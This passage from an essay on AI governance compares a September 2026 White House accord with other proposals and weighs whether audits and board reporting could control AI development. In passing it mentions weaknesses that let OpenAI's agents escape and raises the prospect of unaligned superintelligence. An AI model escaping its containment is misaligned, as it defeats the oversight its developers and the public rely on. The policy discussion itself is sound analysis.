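| Amodei's proposals, September 2026 | Unsafe racing | Companies at first, governments later | No, though two companies have promised to admit evaluators |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Misbehaving models and misuse | Each company | No |

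The accord does little to address the concerns of either view, though it does more for the outcome view than for the process view. An outside auditor might have caught some of the weaknesses that let OpenAI's agents escape. But the accord doesn't limit how capable a system may be, so a company could satisfy all four layers and still build a superintelligence that nobody knew how to align.

The audit changes little for someone whose concern is who makes the decisions. The auditor checks whether a model behaves as the company intends, which offers no protection if the company's intentions are the problem. The reports go to the company's board, which may be no stronger than the OpenAI board whose attempt to remove Altman failed.

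The signatories left open a stronger version, since the text says that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Congress could require the auditors to report to a regulator as well as to the board, and let the regulator suspend training when a company fails to fix a fault. This would give the public some enforceable control without worldwide inspections. Someone convinced that alignment is hopeless would still want the treaty, because an American regulator could suspend only American projects.
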